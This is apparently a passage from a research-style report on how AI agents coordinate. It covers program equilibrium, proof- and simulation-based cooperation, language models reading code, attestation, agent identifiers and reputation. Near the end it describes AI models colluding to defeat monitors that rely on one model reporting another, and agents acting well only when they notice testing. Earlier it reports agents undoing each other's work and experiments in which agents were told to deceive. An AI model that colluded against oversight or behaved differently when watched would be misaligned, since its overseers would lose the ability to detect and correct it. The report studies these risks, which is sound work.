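B does better on average with the low offer, so they fight whenever A is strong. If B knew that A was strong, it would offer 70 units and keep 30 instead of 10. A can't prevent the fight just by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same thing to get 70 units instead of 30.

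In this example, A and B each know that the other exists and what its goal is. The agents that Anthropic told to rewrite the same program didn't know this about each other, but they had no obvious reason to hide their target languages. Telling each other their goals might have helped them more than it would help A and B.

### Coordinating without knowing anyone's mind

Agents can often share a resource without closing any of these gaps. When there are many buyers and sellers, prices can largely determine who gets the resource. Suppose 100 agents each want to buy an hour of computing time and 100 others each have an hour to sell. An organiser matches the highest offers with the lowest asking prices until no further pair would gain from trading, then leaves out the last matched pair. The other matched buyers pay what the excluded buyer offered, and the other matched sellers receive what the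 excluded seller asked.

No agent can get a better price by lying under this rule, so each does best by stating its true value. The organiser keeps the difference between the two prices, and the market loses only its least valuable trade. The buyers and sellers learn nothing about each other's plans or reasons. The rule doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because with one buyer and one seller it would exclude the only pair.

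Traffic rules also let drivers coordinate without knowing each other's goals. A driver at a junction needs to know who goes first, but not where the other driver is going or why. The 5G arbiter likewise kept the shared settings steady without information about how the agents reached their decisions.

These arrangements still depend on some knowledge. A driver has to see the other car and expect its driver to obey the rule. Someone also has to write the rules and enforce them. Anthropic argues that markets, reputation and courts help people cope with dishonesty by changing what people gain from being dishonest, without making anyone a better judge of truth. It argues that agents don't yet have equivalents, since they arrive with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

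A rule that let only one agent at a time change the program could have stopped much of the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment, even if the agents had never learned each other's goals. The machine would have had to enforce the rule so that the agents could not switch it off. But the rule could not have determined which language was right, and the two waiting agents would still have had orders to replace the result.

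## Disclosing code, identity and records

Owners can make their agents less opaque by disclosing information such as the agents' code, who is responsible for them, or how they have behaved before. Since the 1980s, game theorists have modeled the extreme case, in which programs read one another's code before they act.

### Programs that check for copies

Suppose two agents each decide whether to let the other use its spare disk space. Keeping its own space is worth 1 to an agent, and using the other's is worth 3.

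| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A keeps | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sharing is cooperating and keeping is defecting. If both follow their incentives and defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both shared.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a similar example, in which each owner submits a program that receives the other program's text before it chooses. One program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, they get 3 each. If only one does, it defects, and the other owner gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by changing programs alone, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. Cooperation is possible because each owner's choice of program affects what the other program does.

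The arrangement breaks easily. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that both programs defect if one contains an extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Owners who write their programs separately would have to agree on the exact text first.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to how the other program behaves, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

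It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof about the other, whose action depends on finding a proof about the first, so one might expect them to search in circles and then defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If φ stands for "both FairBots cooperate", the argument runs as follows:

1. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates too. Therefore, if φ is provable, φ is true.
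2. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it as well.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ.
4. A proof of φ therefore exists, and both programs find what they need and cooperate.

The third step has a subtle problem, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

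The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if ψ is provable, then φ is true". Suppose that ψ is provable. The system can then prove both ψ and that ψ is provable, which together give a proof of φ. By the premise, φ is then true. So if ψ is provable, φ is true. This conditional is ψ itself, so the system has proved ψ, and φ follows.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch showed that the argument still works for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the exact limit as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies results of this kind with proof-checking software.

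The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two copies of FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

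FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against programs that always defect. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Cooperation by simulation

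Such proofs may be difficult or impossible to find for a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). A program could instead run the other program to determine what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple solution. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it gives its own code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the result. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

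When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating outright. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average. The innermost level returns "cooperate" and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

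An owner facing this program can't do better by submitting one that defects. If the other program cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other owner's average payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] + (1 − q)

This rises with q whenever ε is below 2/3, so always cooperating is best. With a smaller ε, the program gives away less to one that always defects but takes longer to finish against a copy of itself.

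| ε | Simulations needed, on average | Payoff against a program that always defects | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. Each simulated program simulates the two others with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. At ε = 0.05 that average is 1.9, so the number nearly doubles at each level, much like the number of messages among three agents that all answer each other.

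Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, so rival developers wouldn't have to agree on one of these methods.

### Language models as readers of code

Early attempts to play such games with real programs went badly. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Oesterheld recalls another early contest in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. The winner contained such words but defected anyway.

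Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked them to predict whether each of 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict.

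Newer models would probably score higher, but the test was easier than a real encounter because nobody had written these programs to fool a reader. An agent that misjudges one in eight unfamiliar agents would still be easy to exploit. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents revised their programs over ten rounds and could read their opponent's previous program before each revision. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

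The researchers then calculated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game, the plain maximisers always took over.

These results may owe little to open code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents mainly reacted to past behaviour. Each program also played ten moves per round, so it could reward and punish its opponent without reading its code.

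### Strategies in plain words

Glass replaced the code with short documents in ordinary language. In his game, one player has an endowment, reads the other's document, and either splits the money equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the player with the endowment would do. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The table shows four of them, with scores calculated from Claude's decisions and Glass's scoring formula for an endowment of 60.

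| Strategy | Rule | Strategies it shared with | Strategies that shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never share | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The selfish strategy did worst because every strategy except the generous one read its document and refused to share with it. Unfair play could also do well when strategies were open. The cooperation coalition kept everything in its games with four strategies that shared with it, and it finished almost level with the winner.

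Claude applied each document as written, so each strategy's behavior had to match its description. A real agent may behave differently from its public description.

### What open code leaves unsettled

A reader can't tell what a neural network will do by looking at its published weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Written reasoning is easier to read but can leave out the model's real reasons. Other agents could run a copy of the network, but they would also need the original agent's instructions, memory and tool results, because its actions depend on those too. In the formal game, a program receives the same input in a simulation as in real play, but an actual agent might notice when it is being tested and cooperate only then.

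Openness also has a drawback for the agent that offers it. Oesterheld notes that trading firms hide how their programs work because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer that could read the seller's code would offer barely more than 0.4, the least the seller would accept.

Even perfect transparency doesn't determine how agents divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. That minimum is 1 in the disk-space game, so there is an equilibrium in which agent B always shares and agent A shares only a third of the time. B then averages 1 and A about 3.67. B can't gain by submitting a different program, because A's program would then never share. The owners still have to agree on an equilibrium, and they can disagree about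 that as much as they did about the disk space.

Agents that understand each other well may also cooperate against people. Some safety methods rely on one AI model to report another's misbehaviour, and the two can defeat these methods by both keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of such collusion. In their experiments, each program received only a probability estimate of which program it faced. With more accurate estimates, the programs could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread. Levine warns that people might be unable to detect such collusion.

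For this reason, it may be better to disclose an agent's inner workings to an auditor than to other agents. Duclaux and colleagues propose that a system's designer choose how much agents can learn about one another.

### Showing which software is running

An owner could publish one program and run another. Remote attestation makes this harder. When a machine loads a program, a secure chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a known version.

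Comparing fingerprints would make Tennenholtz's copy check practical for neural networks, since agents would not have to interpret each other's weights. The check would still be fragile, because two agents with opposite instructions may match if the fingerprint covers only the model. If it also covers the instructions, hardly any two agents will match, and every update changes the fingerprint.

An auditor could make fingerprints more useful by certifying that a particular version passed certain tests. Other agents would then know which tests it had passed without seeing its code, though tests can't cover every situation. The shared resource would also have to accept only actions that the attested program had signed. Otherwise an owner could run the attested program but use a different one to act on the resource.

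### Identifiers and agent cards

Even a much smaller amount of disclosure would have helped the three agents that kept undoing each other's work on one program. If every change had carried an identifier linked to an owner and a contact address, each agent could have learned that the others existed and asked a person to sort out the conflicting orders. A signature would stop one agent from using another's identifier, if whoever issues identifiers checks who is applying.

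Each running copy needs its own identifier, because a company may be running thousands of copies of one model when only one is causing trouble. But a permanent public identifier would let strangers track everything a person's assistant does. An issuer could reduce this risk by giving the agent a different identifier for each service, while keeping the owner's identity on file in case of a complaint.

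Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for agents from different developers, has each agent publish a card with its name and provider, the tasks it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, reasoning or tools.

This is enough to find an agent and give it a job, but a card isn't meant to state whose interests the agent puts first or what it has promised to others. The provider writes the card, so its claims about the agent's skills are cheap talk unless somebody checks them.

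*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public catalogue, found that developers generally published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and how they managed risks. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documents 30 widely used agents under six headings, including legal matters, autonomy and control, and safety. These catalogues can help a company choose an agent. But an operator who finds an unfamiliar process on a server needs to know whose it is and what it has been told to do, and a catalogue of products cannot contain that information.

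### Reputation

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare agents to fishing boats that are warned of whales. Ninety boats turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch. If nobody can fine the ten or hold it against them, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue, as Anthropic does, that agents have no reputation to lose.

Reputation deters defection only if agents can't easily replace their names. Suppose agents play the disk-space game repeatedly and nobody shares with an agent that has ever defected. An agent that defects once gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so defecting leaves it worse off if it expects to play even one more round.

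But if an agent can return under a new name for a fee below 1, it can defect every time and still be better off. A higher fee would prevent this, as would refusing to share with newcomers in their first round, but both measures would also penalize honest newcomers.

A good record is also weak evidence about rare failures. An agent that breaks one promise in a hundred has a 37% chance of keeping its first hundred. An agent planning a single large fraud can first build a perfect record on small jobs. A developer can also replace the model behind a trusted name, so a record should show which version of the model it covers.

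### Checking declarations against effects

When an agent's use of a resource is easy to measure, an operator can compare what the agent declares with what it does, without access to its code or reasoning. The 5G arbiter paper proposes this check but does not test it.

Detecting a false declaration from an agent's record takes time. Suppose an agent always declares that it will use 10 units but uses 11 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. After one round, an excess of one unit is within normal variation. After 16 rounds, the standard error of its average is half a unit, so an average of 11 is two standard errors above the declaration. Even then, about two in a hundred honest agents would look at least as bad by chance, so expelling an agent on this evidence alone would be harsh.

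Penalties for using too much also encourage agents to declare more than they need, which leaves capacity idle. The operator would have to charge for unused reservations as well.

The method works well for computing time or bandwidth, which a meter can record separately for each agent. It is harder to apply to a codebase, where the damage from an edit may appear weeks later and depend on what other agents have changed since. A signed log of every action would at least let investigators reconstruct the order of events.

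### Who can require disclosure

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government published in August, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, so it can issue identifiers, keep complete logs and inspect any instruction without asking permission. The three agents rewriting one program and Cursor's agents were all in this setting.

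In the next setting, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. They can require signed identifiers, metering and deposits for entry, but they can't inspect each other's agents at will. The companies that share drone airspace near Dallas already accept similar requirements for their flight plans.

In open environments such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents, and controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things still missing. A single website can refuse agents that don't identify themselves, but until a common standard exists, it will also turn away honest agents whose owners have no accepted way to vouch for them.
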